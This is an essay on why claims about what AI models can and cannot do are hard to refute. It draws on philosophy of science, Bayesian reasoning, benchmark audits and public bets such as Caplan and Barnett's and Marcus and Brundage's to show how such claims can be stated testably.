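# Why claims about what AI models can and cannot do resist refutation, and how to settle them

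## Why the same evidence leaves both sides of a dispute about AI unmoved

A capability claim is a statement that an artificial intelligence (AI) model can, cannot or usually does accomplish some kind of task. Examples are "this model can find new mathematical proofs" and "these systems cannot plan". Companies make capability claims to sell products, researchers make them in papers, and governments rely on them when they decide which systems need restrictions. Tests often fail to settle these claims, even though they look like plain statements of fact. People who disagree about a model look at the same result and keep their opinions, because each side can explain the result in a way that fits its own claim. Such explanations are quite often true. Philosophers of science have worked on this problem for more than a century, and probability theory gives a fairly exact account of when it is reasonable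 to ignore a test result.

### The car wash exchange

Early in 2026, a user of the social network Mastodon told four chatbots that he wanted to wash his car and that the car wash was 50 metres away, then asked whether he should walk or drive. All four recommended walking, which would leave the car at home. The question spread to the programmers' forum Hacker News, where it drew 943 comments, according to *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (Jo, 2026).

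IBM's magazine article *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge doesn’t mean what you think* describes two opposing reactions. Sceptics took the answer as proof that AI isn't very intelligent. Defenders blamed the people asking, and one called the question a "stupid and unclear example." The trick had stopped working by the time the article appeared. Marina Danilevsky, a research scientist at IBM, said this was because the question was on Reddit and had "been learned."

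Together, those replies mean that a model's answer to the question is no longer evidence for either side. One side can blame a wrong answer on a bad question, and the other can attribute a right answer to luck or earlier exposure to the answer.

But each reply is partly right. In *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, Wunderlich put the question to 53 models for Opper, a firm that sells access to them, and also had 10,000 people answer it by choosing between "walk" and "drive". Of the people, 28.5% wrongly chose "walk". Some of the models' correct answers were also luck. On a single try 11 models answered correctly, but when Wunderlich asked each model ten more times, only 5 were right every time. One of the original 11, Perplexity's Sonar, had answered "drive" on the grounds that walking burns calories and producing food pollutes. In the ten further tries it gave the same reasons but answered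 "walk" every time.

### What goes into a test

These disputes are mostly about large language models (LLMs). An LLM is a program containing billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, which a company sets by training the program to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of writing. The prompt is the text given to the model. It includes the user's question and any instructions that the company or an app developer has placed before it, which the user may never see. A run is one complete attempt at a task. Two runs of the same prompt can end differently because most products pick each word partly at random.

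A harness is the software around a model that gives it instructions and tools (such as web search or a place to execute code), keeps memory and decides whether to try again after an error. The transcript is the full record of the model's inputs and outputs, including tool use. An "agent" is a model that acts through tools over many steps. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* notes in its list of definitions that anyone who tests an agent is testing the model and the harness together.

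These distinctions matter even for a question as small as the car wash. Jo ran it 20 times under each of six conditions on one model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, with the distance changed to 100 metres. Given only the question, the model answered "drive" in 0 of 20 runs, and telling it to act as an expert adviser changed nothing. Adding facts about the user, including that the car was parked in the driveway, raised the score to 6 of 20. Jo then replaced those facts with an outline borrowed from job-interview coaching, which required the model to write down the situation, task, action and result in that order, and the score rose to 17 of 20. The outline contains no information about cars, but it makes the model state the goal of the trip before recommending anything.

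*Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), a follow-up, tested the same outline on the next version of the model. Alone, the outline gave 20 correct answers in 20 runs, and then 100 in 100. Inside two longer prompts of the kind that companies put into finished products, it gave 6 in 20 and 0 in 20. These are small studies of one question, but they show how two people could disagree about whether Claude can solve the car wash problem and both have genuine transcripts to support them.

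### Popper's demand, and the ways around it

The standard complaint about claims that survive every result comes from the philosopher Karl Popper. In *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1934), he proposed that a theory belongs to empirical science only if it is falsifiable, meaning that some possible observation would contradict it. "All swans are white" is falsifiable because a single black swan would contradict it. In later work, Popper's favourite contrast was the psychology of Alfred Adler. If one man pushes a child into the water to drown it and another dies trying to save a child, an Adlerian can explain both acts by feelings of inferiority, so neither act could have counted against the theory.

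Popper also saw that a determined defender can protect a falsifiable theory by inventing an extra hypothesis for the occasion, adjusting a definition, or casting doubt on the experimenter. These moves are common in arguments about AI. "The prompt was bad" is an extra hypothesis, "that isn't really reasoning" adjusts a definition, and "you probably fed it the answer" casts doubt on the experimenter. We can call an explanation a rescue when somebody offers it after an unwelcome result and it leaves the original claim intact.

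Popper accepted an extra hypothesis to rescue a theory if it exposed the theory to new tests. The car wash rescues meet that standard better than one might expect. If the prompt was at fault, a better prompt should produce the right answer. Jo's results support this prediction only partly, because the question itself stayed the same throughout and the extra facts about the car did little, so "unclear question" isn't quite the right diagnosis.

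The claim that models have merely memorised this one question can also be tested. If it is true, they should still fail new questions with the same structure. Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, built 1,145 such questions. In each, a user wants to do something impossible, such as carry water in a slotted spoon or light a lighter 50 metres under water, and includes numbers that could prompt the model to calculate an answer. The best of the twelve models tested, Claude Opus 4.7, pointed out the impossibility and declined to go on in 54.8% of cases. Eight of the twelve did so in less than 30%.

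So the sceptic's rescue survives its test, but Wu and colleagues kept only the questions on which a strong model had failed, so their percentages don't estimate how often this happens in ordinary use. They also looked at cases where a model had noticed the problem and carried on regardless. When they removed the task and asked about the underlying fact, the models could often supply it. They call this a failure of "elicitation, not competence", where elicitation is the effort testers put into getting a model's best performance. That finding helps the defender, so both sides can cite the same experiment.

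### No test checks a claim on its own

Rescues are always available for a reason that the physicist Pierre Duhem set out in *The Aim and Structure of Physical Theory* (1906). A physicist never tests one hypothesis in isolation. The prediction follows only from the hypothesis together with a set of auxiliary assumptions about the instruments, the conditions and the rest of physics. Writing $H$ for the hypothesis, $A_1$ to $A_n$ for the auxiliary assumptions and $O$ for the predicted observation:

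$$(H \land A_1 \land A_2 \land \dots \land A_n) \rightarrow O$$

If $O$ does not occur, the physicist can deduce that at least one item on the left is false, but not which one. The philosopher W. V. Quine extended the point to knowledge in general in "Two Dogmas of Empiricism" (1951), arguing that one can hold on to any statement, whatever happens, by making drastic enough changes to one's other beliefs. The combined thesis is called the Duhem–Quine problem.

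In the 1840s, for example, Uranus was off the course that Newton's theory predicted. Urbain Le Verrier kept the theory, attributed the discrepancy to an unseen planet, and calculated where it had to be. Observers in Berlin found Neptune there in 1846. Mercury was off course too, and Le Verrier again proposed an unseen planet, which came to be known as Vulcan, but nobody ever found it. This time Newton's theory was wrong, and Einstein's general relativity accounted for the discrepancy in 1915. Le Verrier defended Newton's theory the same way both times, and astronomers could tell the successful defense from the failed one because each predicted where a planet would be.

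A failed task shows that a model cannot do it only if the tester had the right version, the prompt was fair, the harness worked, the run was typical and the grading was sound. Each of these goes wrong in practice. Jo's first grading program searched the answers for the words "walk" and "drive" and classed every answer that discussed both as ambiguous, so it gave a score of 0% under every condition, including those in which the model had recommended driving. Anthropic had a more serious problem with Claude Opus 4.5 on CORE-Bench, a set of tasks in which an agent has to reproduce the results of published research. The model first scored 42%. Then a researcher found several faults, including a grader that rejected "96.12" because the required answer was "96.124991…". With the faults repaired and a less restrictive harness, the model scored 95%. The first score was clearly a poor measure of what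 the model could do, though the two figures don't show how much of the difference came from the grading and how much from the harness.

Leaving out the model's version causes a particular problem, because what AI can do keeps changing. In *Retroactively Validated Hype* (2026), the statistician Andrew Gelman describes a pattern in which a company claims that its AI can do something, critics show that it can't, and a year later it can. One of his examples is a puzzle about a chess variant in which knights and bishops swap both their starting squares and their moves, which leaves the game exactly as it was. OpenAI's o1 missed this and said the variant added new complexity. In the comments, one reader reported that a newer model, GPT-5.2, got it right immediately. Another reported that Gemini 3 failed in its fast mode but recognised the mistake in its slower "thinking" mode, and added that the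 puzzle and its solution were by then on the internet, where the model could have picked them up. The critics were right about o1 and the first reader was right about GPT-5.2, so if the disputed claim is only about "AI", with no version or date, both sides can keep citing correct evidence indefinitely.

A reported success also depends on auxiliary assumptions, namely that the answer wasn't in the training data, that no human supplied the decisive step, that the result wasn't the only good one in fifty attempts, and that the grader wasn't fooled.

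### How far a result should move anybody

We can calculate this with Bayes' rule, which gives the probability a person should assign to a claim after seeing some evidence. The result depends on the probability they assigned before and on how likely the evidence was if the claim is true and if it is false. Here, those likelihoods depend on two error rates. The false-fail rate, $f$, is the probability that a model that can do the task fails the test. The false-pass rate, $q$, is the probability that a report of success appears even though the model lacks the claimed ability.

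Take a believer who gives 90% to "it can" and a sceptic who gives it 20%. The model fails. Suppose for simplicity that a model without the ability always fails. For somebody who started at probability $p$, the new probability is

$$P(\text{can} \mid \text{failure}) = \frac{p f}{p f + (1 - p)}$$

If a capable model would fail a test 60% of the time, seeing a model fail lowers the believer's confidence that it is capable only from 90% to 84% (0.54 / (0.54 + 0.10)), and the sceptic's from 20% to 13%. If a capable model would fail only 5% of the time, the same result would lower the believer's confidence to 31% and the sceptic's to about 1%.

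For a reported success there is one more quantity, the probability $s$ that a capable model would yield such a report:

$$P(\text{can} \mid \text{reported success}) = \frac{p s}{p s + (1 - p) q}$$

Suppose a sceptic thinks there is a 20% chance that a model has some ability, and that reports of success turn up 80% of the time when the ability is present ($s$ = 80%). If such reports also turn up 40% of the time when the ability is missing, a report raises the sceptic's estimate to only 33%, so the sceptic still doubts the model has the ability. If the false-pass rate is 2%, the same report raises the estimate to 91%.

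| What happened | Believer, starting at 90% | Sceptic, starting at 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Failure, false-fail rate 60% | 84% | 13% |
| Failure, false-fail rate 5% | 31% | 1% |
| Reported success, false-pass rate 40% | 95% | 33% |
| Reported success, false-pass rate 2% | over 99% | 91% |

This happens because a reported success multiplies everyone's odds by $s/q$, which is 2 for the careless report and 40 for the careful one. The sceptic starts at odds of 1 to 4, so the careless report raises those odds to 1 to 2 and the careful one raises them to 10 to 1.

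All of this assumes that the two people agree about the quality of the test, and usually they don't. Suppose the believer thinks the prompt was very bad and puts the false-fail rate at 60%, while the sceptic thinks the test was fine and puts it at 5%. After the model fails, the believer puts the chance that it has the ability at 84%, and the sceptic puts it at 1%. They began 70 points apart and are now 83 points apart, though neither has made a mistake in reasoning. They disagree about the test, even though they appear to be arguing about the model.

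It is therefore rational to discount the result of a bad test. But choosing the error rate after seeing the result violates Bayes' rule. A believer who would have called the question fair if the model had passed can't justify setting $f$ at 60% after it fails, which is one reason to commit to a test beforehand.

Rates as bad as 60% are realistic for some tasks. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports an audit that found both kinds of error in what was then a standard benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with automatic scoring. The benchmark consists of 500 real problems from open-source software, and a model passes if its repair satisfies a set of hidden tests. Engineers reviewed 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs, and found serious flaws in the tests or the description of 59.4% of them. For example, one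 set of tests required a function called `get_annotation`, which the problem never mentioned, so a correct repair under any other name failed. The 59.4% covers only problems OpenAI had picked because they gave o3 trouble, so it isn't the false-fail rate of the whole benchmark. The flawed problems come to about 16% of the 500. But the 59.4% does make a failure on one of those 138 problems weak evidence that a model lacks the ability being tested.

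Some passes on the same benchmark were also weaker evidence of ability than they seemed. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the hidden tests required a parameter that the description left out, and in its written reasoning the model recalled that the software had gained such a parameter around a later release. This is contamination, which means that the test questions or their answers were in the training data. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce some of the official repairs or problem texts from memory, and it stopped reporting scores on the benchmark.

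Each remedy lowers at least one of these two rates, and a few lower both. Testers can lower the false-fail rate by trying several wordings, repeating the runs, giving the model proper tools, and making sure they are testing the model the claim is about. They can lower the false-pass rate by letting outsiders read the record, using new questions, and deciding in advance what will count as a success.

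### Mossel's refutability gap

The mathematician Elchanan Mossel has applied Popper's standard to the most ambitious capability claims, those in which an AI makes a scientific discovery. In *LLMs, Reasoning and Plagiarism*, Mossel (2026) argues that such claims are not refutable as people currently report them, a problem Mossel has also called the "refutability gap". When a model produces an apparently new proof, it may have reasoned its way to something nobody knew, or it may have retrieved somebody's work and rephrased it without credit, which in science amounts to plagiarism. Mossel objects that outsiders cannot tell which happened.

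The argument is that reports of discoveries made with AI are hard to verify, for four reasons. First, nobody outside the company can search the training data to rule out that the finding was already there, possibly in another language or formulation. Second, companies keep updating their models, so even the original team may be unable to repeat its experiment. Third, the reports generally come without transcripts, so readers can't see how much the scientists supplied through their prompts. Even the transcript of a single chat may not be enough, since many products carry summaries from one chat to the next. Fourth, researchers seldom publish their failed attempts or any estimate of what they would have achieved in the same time without AI.

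Mossel observes that false claims of novelty can arise without anybody lying. The model typically reports only that it searched for the result and could not find it, and the human then declares the result new.

Mossel wants four things to be public before a discovery by an AI counts as scientifically valid: the code that trained the model, the training data in searchable form, the model's architecture and weights, and the full log of prompts and responses that led to the discovery. Mossel considers the log the easiest of these to control for and the data perhaps the most important.

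Suppose a company announces that its model has proved an open conjecture without help. That announcement contains several claims, and some hold up much better than others.

Anyone with the training can check whether the proof is correct by reading it, or by running it through a proof-checking program if it is in a suitable formal language. They need none of Mossel's four items. The claim that the result is new is refutable in Popper's sense, since one earlier paper with the same theorem would refute it. The search for such a paper may be long and may miss something, but mathematicians have the same trouble with each other's theorems.

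The claim that the model found the proof unaided is a separate one. Mossel is right that, without the transcript, an outsider could not tell whether the model had the key idea or a mathematician typed it in.

The training data could help show whether the model derived the proof or recalled it, but might not settle the question because, as Mossel concedes, the same idea could be there in a form that no search would catch. Researchers can also make progress without the data. If nobody had a solution when the company finished training the model, the model can't have memorised one, and a transcript would show whether it looked one up later. Mossel suggests a similar research project that would compare how models do on older results and on newly derived ones.

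Mossel's four demands do the least to address the last complaint. Judging whether AI speeds up science requires a record of failed attempts and a comparison with unaided researchers, and the demands include neither. A company could meet all four by publishing its code, data, weights and the log of the successful conversation, and still not disclose 200 conversations that led nowhere.

Few models could meet Mossel's demands. Mossel notes that none of the major commercial models has public training data and names IBM's Granite family as an exception. Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026), in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, distinguish closed models, which take in text and return text through a procedure that the company keeps hidden, from open-weight models, which anyone with the hardware can download and run. Read literally, Mossel's demands exclude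 every closed model and any open-weight model whose makers keep the training data to themselves. Michaelov and colleagues list a few model families whose makers publish nearly everything (Pythia, OLMo, SmolLM), but none of these is a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable general-purpose models of the day. No discovery by a frontier model could then be valid, not even a theorem whose proof every expert accepts, so the demands can't be right as a rule about theorems.

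Michaelov and colleagues ask for different degrees of openness depending on what a researcher wants to conclude, which seems the better approach. A closed model is enough to show that some system can do a task at all, or to produce solutions that people can check on their own, such as mathematical proofs. But closed models, as companies now offer them, cannot support most conclusions about the model itself, such as how well it will perform next month, whether it is better than a rival, or why it behaves as it does. The version may change, and nobody outside the company can separate the effects of the model from those of the hidden software around it. Companies could fix the first problem by letting users pick an exact version and promising to keep it available, but Michaelov and colleagues knew of none that gave such assurances.

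Error rates also show where "not refutable" goes too far. Secrecy about the data raises the false-pass rate, but usually not enough to make a success uninformative. A sceptic who puts the rate at 40% should still raise their probability from 20% to 33%. The word "unaided" in an announcement without a transcript is weaker evidence. If the company would have published the same announcement whether or not a mathematician had supplied the key idea, the announcement multiplies the odds by 1, and the sceptic should stay at 20%. Releasing the full transcripts would change that, and a company can do so without giving away its weights.

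## Writing the claim so that it could turn out false

"Claude can solve the car wash problem" might mean that the model has solved it once, that it usually solves it, or only that nothing in the nature of language models prevents it. Jo's results support some of these readings and contradict others, because the model's score depended heavily on the prompt. Two people need to have the same claim in mind before they can usefully disagree about that evidence.

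### Four claims that share the word "can"

| Claim | Example | What would refute it | Who has to supply what |
|---|---|---|---|
| It has happened once | "Sonnet 4.5 got the car wash question right" | Evidence that the success wasn't real, such as a grading error or a human who typed in the key step | Whoever reports the success produces the transcript |
| It happens at a stated rate | "With this prompt, Sonnet 4.5 gets it right in at least 80% of runs" | A fair sample of runs with a success rate clearly below 80% | Whoever states the rate publishes the sample, failures included |
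| It never happens with this model | "Sonnet 4.5 never gets it right" | One genuine success | Whoever says "never" shows a serious attempt to get a success; after that, the other side has to produce one |
| It is impossible for this kind of system | "No language model can get it right" | One genuine success by any system of that kind, now or later | Whoever says "impossible" defines the kind and explains why every member of it must fail |

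One genuine success refutes the claim that models "never" do a task or that it is "impossible" for them, but no number of failures proves either claim. "Impossible" is easier to refute because it also covers models that nobody has built yet. Someone who has watched ten chatbots fail has good evidence about those ten. To claim that "no language model can" do the task, they also need a reason why other models would fail, such as a proof that the design can't carry out the necessary computation.

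A single result is weak evidence for or against a claim about a rate. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026), a paper on using test results to choose training data, calls one failed item "an observation rather than a diagnosis". The number of runs a tester needs depends on how precise the stated rate is.

Luck complicates all four claims. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, imagine a program that ignores its input and picks every piece of text at random. If it has 100,000 pieces to choose from, the probability that it writes one particular 20-piece answer is 1 in $10^{100}$. That isn't zero, but nobody would say that the program can answer the question. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026), a study of how models learn to reason, handles this with two thresholds. If $P(q)$ is the probability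 that a model solves task $q$ in one run, then

$$P(q) \le \varepsilon \;\text{ means "practically never"}, \qquad P(q) \ge \delta \;\text{ means "reliably"}$$

where $\varepsilon$ is very close to zero and $\delta$ is whatever rate the researchers have decided to call reliable. Many arguments are about tasks that lie between the two. If a model solves a task in 30% of runs, somebody who tries five times has an 83% chance of seeing at least one success and is almost certain to see a failure too.

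### Austin's missed putt

Claims about ability are hard to refute even when they are about people. In his lecture "Ifs and Cans" (1956), the Oxford philosopher J. L. Austin described missing a very short putt and being annoyed because he could have holed it. He meant that he could have holed it in exactly those conditions, not that he would have holed it on a smoother green. He thought he could still be right about this despite the miss, and that further putts might support his claim. This conflicts with an obvious definition of ability, that a person can do something if they would succeed on trying.

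The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* gives one defense of the definition, which separates general from specific ability. A trained tennis player who is miles from a court and has no racquet has the general ability to serve but lacks the specific ability to do it now. Perhaps the golfer had the general ability to sink such putts but lacked the specific ability on that occasion. The article also describes the philosopher Anthony Kenny's reverse of Austin's case, in which a hopeless darts player hits the bullseye once in a lifetime. Most people still wouldn't say that he can hit it.

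A screenshot of a chatbot's blunder or brilliant answer isn't much evidence about its general ability, which is what people usually want to know about. The blunder may be a slip on a task the chatbot can usually do, and the brilliant answer may be luck.

### What it means for a model to "try"

Harding and Sharadin adapt the old definition to language models. On their analysis, a model has a capability if it would reliably succeed when it "tried". Written out, with $B$ for the background conditions (the prompt, the tools, the way the software picks words) and $q$ for the individual tasks:

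$$\exists B \text{ such that, reliably across } q:\quad \text{tries}(q, B) \rightarrow \text{succeeds}(q, B)$$

The word "reliably" allows for occasional failures. Requiring success only under some suitable conditions means a bad prompt doesn't count against the model, much as poor lighting doesn't take away an art expert's ability to spot a fake.

The "trying" condition excludes coincidental successes. Suppose a user tells a model to output 57 whatever the question, and then asks for the sum of 23 and 34. The model outputs 57, which is correct, but it hasn't added anything. Harding and Sharadin count a model as trying to do a task if doing that task is the best explanation of its output. To test this, they suggest checking that the answer changes when the tester alters something relevant (24 in place of 23) but not when the change is irrelevant ("plus" in place of the "+" sign). For the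 car wash question, the tester could add that the user is going there to meet a friend. A model that was working out what the trip requires should then switch from "drive" to "walk".

The Stanford Encyclopedia article reserves the word "ability" for agents, and many people would object that a program doesn't try to do anything. Harding and Sharadin reply that the word doesn't matter to their argument, since they only need it as a label for the best explanation of an output. They concede that the test can't distinguish two abilities that lead to the same behaviour in every situation, as may be true of "genuine" understanding and a very good grasp of which words go together. They also concede that it is sometimes unclear which changes matter. In translation, for instance, any change to the text changes the task.

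A more practical worry is that Harding and Sharadin's procedure discards the outputs on which the model wasn't trying, so a determined defender of an ability claim could dismiss every failure that way. They want testers to choose the criterion for trying in advance, and they warn against ability claims that rest on the few tasks where a model "tried". Without those two safeguards, the analysis would make it easy to protect an ability claim from refutation.

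The definition also faces an old counterexample, which the philosopher Keith Lehrer raised about people. Somebody with a pathological horror of red sweets would take one if they chose to, but they can't bring themselves to choose to, so it seems wrong to say that they can take one. A model trained to refuse a task is in a similar position. On Harding and Sharadin's analysis, it may well have the capability. That answer is useful to somebody worried about misuse, since another prompt might get past the refusal, but a customer who needs the task done would reasonably say that the model can't do it.

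### Whether the test measures the ability it is named after

A model can pass a test reliably and still lack the ability the test is named after. Psychologists use the term construct validity for how well a test measures what it is supposed to measure. Harding and Sharadin give the example of a man who says he can recognise forged Ming vases. If the testers show him only vases from the Yuan dynasty, his score is evidence about his skill with Ming vases only to the extent that the two kinds are alike.

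They also give the real case of BERT, a 2018 language model that scored well on tests of whether one sentence follows from another. Other researchers found that simple rules, such as accepting any conclusion that shared enough words with the premises, explained most of its success. When they wrote examples where those rules gave the wrong answer, BERT did much worse.

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) criticizes AI researchers for reporting a score on a mathematics benchmark as though it were mathematical ability. One remedy is to combine many benchmarks and look for the common abilities behind the scores, as psychologists do with questionnaires. Kearns found that the standard statistical method for this mostly measures model size. A version that treats size separately fitted the data better and produced abilities that were easier to interpret.

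Claiming that a model "understands economics" is more interesting than claiming that it "scores 90% on this exam", but harder to check, because people can dispute whether any exam tests understanding. A good compromise is to name the exam and state, before the model takes it, what both sides would conclude from a pass.

### What a testable claim has to fix

A claim about a model is ready for testing when it settles six things:

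- the system, meaning the model, its version and the software around it
- the task population, which is the whole set of tasks the claim covers and from which the tester draws a sample
- the success threshold, both for a single task and for the set
- the resources, including tools, time, money, attempts and human help
- the deadline
- the judge, with a way to resolve disagreements

In 2024, Elon Musk guessed that AI would be "smarter than any one human" by about the end of 2025. He gave a deadline but few other specifics. Marcus, in *$10 million says we won't see human-superior AGI*, reports that an investor offered to bet $10 million against the prediction. To settle such a bet, the two sides would first have had to agree on what "smarter" meant.

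Khoja's forecasts in *AI and Its Consequences* are much better specified. One concerns a system that watches chess games and enforces the rule that a player who touches a piece must move it. The system must miss fewer than 1% of blatant violations and give reasonable grounds for its decision in over 90% of ambiguous cases. Another forecast is that by the end of March 2027, AI agents will complete software tasks that take a human at least eight hours, with a 50% success rate. It names the evaluation group METR as a judge. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) estimated that public models could complete tasks that take a human up to 27 hours, so that forecast came true early.

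Slogans take more work. "Language models cannot reason" is a claim of impossibility, and the usual thought behind it is that models match problems to familiar ones and fail when the resemblance goes. A sceptic who believes this could sign the following:

> No language model that OpenAI, Anthropic or Google offers to the public on 1 March 2027 can reason through logic problems without tools or web search. Two puzzle writers will write 200 new problems, each in a familiar wording and in an unfamiliar one that requires the same steps. Each model will attempt every version once and may write out as much working as its maker allows. We will withdraw the claim if any model solves at least 80% of the unfamiliar versions and scores no more than five percentage points lower on them than on the familiar ones. Two logicians, one chosen by each side, will check the answers by 1 June 2027, and a third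 will settle any disagreements.

This is narrower than the slogan, since it covers three companies and one kind of problem. A sceptic may also object that a model could pass without "really" reasoning. They should then say what other result would change their mind. If no result would, their claim is about the nature of reasoning, and tests of what models can do have no bearing on it.

"PhD-level intelligence" has a different fault. Doctoral students pass exams, but they earn the degree by doing original research over several years, and a model could match them at one and not the other. A company that meant the research could put it like this:

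> By 31 December 2027, our best public model will write thesis chapters in economics, mathematics and history as good as those of doctoral students. For each field, examiners will draw 20 research questions from thesis proposals written after the model's release. The model may search the web, run code and spend up to $1,000 per chapter. It gets one attempt and no human help after the first instruction. We and our critics will together choose three examiners per field, who will read the model's and students' chapters in mixed order with the names removed. We will withdraw the claim if, in any field, the examiners' acceptance rate for the model's chapters is more than ten percentage points below their rate for the students' chapters.

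### When "language model" comes to include a calculator

Both rewritten claims state whether the model may use tools, because these disputes tend to shift between the model alone and the model with tools. Strictly speaking, the language model is only the part that predicts text, and the harness adds the rest. Michaelov and colleagues doubt that the whole system is still a language model, and they mention the alternative name "LLM-equipped software tool". They cite an experiment in which a model with a calculator did better at arithmetic than the same model alone.

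Suppose a sceptic said in 2022 that language models can't multiply large numbers, and a chatbot now does it by running a short program. The sceptic can fairly say that the program did the multiplying and that the claim was about what a system learns from predicting text. Some sceptics write this restriction into the claim from the start. *Gary Marcus 2029 AI predications*, a question on the prediction market Manifold, includes the prediction for 2029 that "Pure LLMs will still hallucinate (alternative architectures may do better)."

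The enthusiast replies that we let accountants use calculators when we judge their work. People use the whole product, and the model had to identify the need for a program, write a correct one and interpret the result. "Pure" is also hard to define. Harding and Sharadin count only the mathematical function at the core as the model. This excludes even the step that turns its scores into words, so no user has ever interacted with the model alone in this sense. They think the boundary is largely a matter of convention, and suggest treating whatever stays the same across all tests as part of the model.

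I think what matters here is the conclusion somebody wants to draw.

A sceptic who says "Language models can't do arithmetic, so don't let a chatbot do your accounts" is giving advice about a product, so the test has to allow the product's tools. An enthusiast who concludes that predicting text is enough to teach a machine arithmetic has to test the model without them. Either rule is fair if the speaker sets it before the test, but changing it after seeing the result shields the claim from refutation.

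### Caplan and Barnett on economics exams

In January 2023 the economist Bryan Caplan gave ChatGPT his latest midterm in labor economics. He had predicted a C-, but it scored 31 out of 100, as he reported in *ChatGPT Takes My Midterm and Gets a D*. Matthew Barnett, then a researcher at Epoch AI, offered a bet, and Caplan published the terms in *AI Bet!*. By 30 January 2029, Caplan will give his six most recent midterms to an AI of Barnett's choice, with one attempt at each, and grade the answers as if a student had written them. Barnett wins $500 if the AI gets at least an A- on five of the six. If Barnett thinks an exam or its grading was unfair, he can appeal to the economist Alex Tabarrok, who can replace that exam with an earlier one.

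These terms cover nearly everything on the list, but they leave a gap in the resources because Caplan and Barnett wrote nothing about tools. That hardly mattered in early 2023, but an AI with web search could now look up any answer key Caplan has posted on his blog.

GPT-4 came out two months after the bet. When a reader gave it the same midterm, it scored 73, an A, according to Caplan in *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A*. Caplan first thought his blog post had got into the training data. Friends told him it hadn't, and he then tested the idea with an exam from a new course. *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A* reports that GPT-4 got the highest score in the class. Caplan had already admitted that "Base rates have clearly failed me", but he did not concede, because he still gave himself a 10–15% chance of winning by luck.

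The grading shows why the appeal clause is there. In *GPT-4 takes Bryan Caplan's midterm and gets an A*, Barnett ran the first exam separately and gave it 66. On a question about credit markets, GPT-4 answered "false" in Caplan's run and "true" in Barnett's. On another question, it denied in both runs that licensing car mechanics will "definitely" raise their wages, and both graders took off most of the points. One of Barnett's readers defended that answer, arguing that a licence that is easy to get might not reduce the number of mechanics.

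Other people doubted that the exam was a good measure of economics. *GPT-4 Fails Economics* reports that at about the same time, an economist at the University of Rochester gave GPT-4 nine questions from his own final exams, and it scored 4 out of 90. Part of the reason for the difference may be that Caplan's exam included two questions about what particular economists had written. GPT-4 got full marks on both, but only 3 out of 10 on the mechanics question, which requires working through supply and demand. Because the bet is only about Caplan's exams, it can be settled without resolving that doubt, but a win for Barnett won't show that AI has mastered economics.

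The bet runs until January 2029. In early 2025, a market listed on Manifold's *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines* gave Caplan a 7% chance of winning.

### Scott Alexander on image composition

Image generators in 2022 often mixed up the parts of a scene, for example by putting a hat on the wrong character. In June of that year Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, bet a commenter called Vitor $100 that this would change within three years. They agreed on five prompts, one of which was for a picture of a man in a factory looking at a cat wearing a top hat. Alexander would choose a model and have it make ten pictures for each prompt. He would win if, for at least three of the prompts, at least one of the ten pictures was correct in every detail. If they disagreed about the result, the writer Gwern would decide.

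Three months later Alexander announced that he had won, based on pictures from Google's Imagen. Imagen wouldn't draw people, so he had replaced the humans in the prompts with robots. Readers objected to this change and to doubtful details in the pictures. Edwin Chen, the head of the data-labelling company Surge AI, had his staff assess the pictures, and they found that Imagen hadn't met the standard. Alexander withdrew the announcement and agreed to wait. In July 2025 he declared victory again, using pictures from ChatGPT's newer image generator that did match the prompts.

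The bet's terms were good, and the trouble came when Alexander did not follow them. He changed the task after making the bet and then judged the result himself. "Correct in every detail" was also less exact than it sounds, since someone still has to decide whether a blurry object on a llama's tail is a bell. Because the bet had a fixed date, we can say that Vitor's side was right about Imagen and wrong about 2025.

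### Marcus and Brundage on ten tasks

In December 2024, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of generative AI, made a much broader bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. They set out the terms in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*. Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. The tasks include following the plot of a new film, learning almost any new video game within hours, writing 10,000 lines of bug-free code, and converting mathematical proofs into a form a computer can check. Three others are to write Pulitzer-calibre books, write Oscar-calibre screenplays and make Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries, all with little or no human help.

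If Brundage loses, he gives $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice, and if Marcus loses, he gives $2,000 to one of Brundage's choice. At those odds, Brundage needs about a 91% chance of winning to break even. Both pledged to donate their amounts whatever the outcome, so the result decides only who picks the charity.

Marcus and Brundage suggested a limit for each task of about $1 million in computing and ten person-weeks of effort, and they ruled out using ten completely separate systems. A panel that both men accept will judge, with broad discretion.

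Most of the dispute has been about the tasks. One reader objected that the three prize-calibre tasks ask for far more than general intelligence, since very few humans could do them. This matters because Brundage can reach only seven tasks without those three, so he needs at least one of them. After publication, the two men also amended the wording to require that biographies and obituaries match those in the *New York Times* in length and quality. After the mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns about the proof task, they limited it to proofs that rely on results already in the computer libraries and set the threshold at 20 papers out of 20.

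In January 2025, 54 forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning. The bet is still open in late 2026, but the proof task now looks achievable. Anthropic's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (November 2026) describes a complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that AI agents wrote in 11 days under one researcher, well within ten person-weeks.

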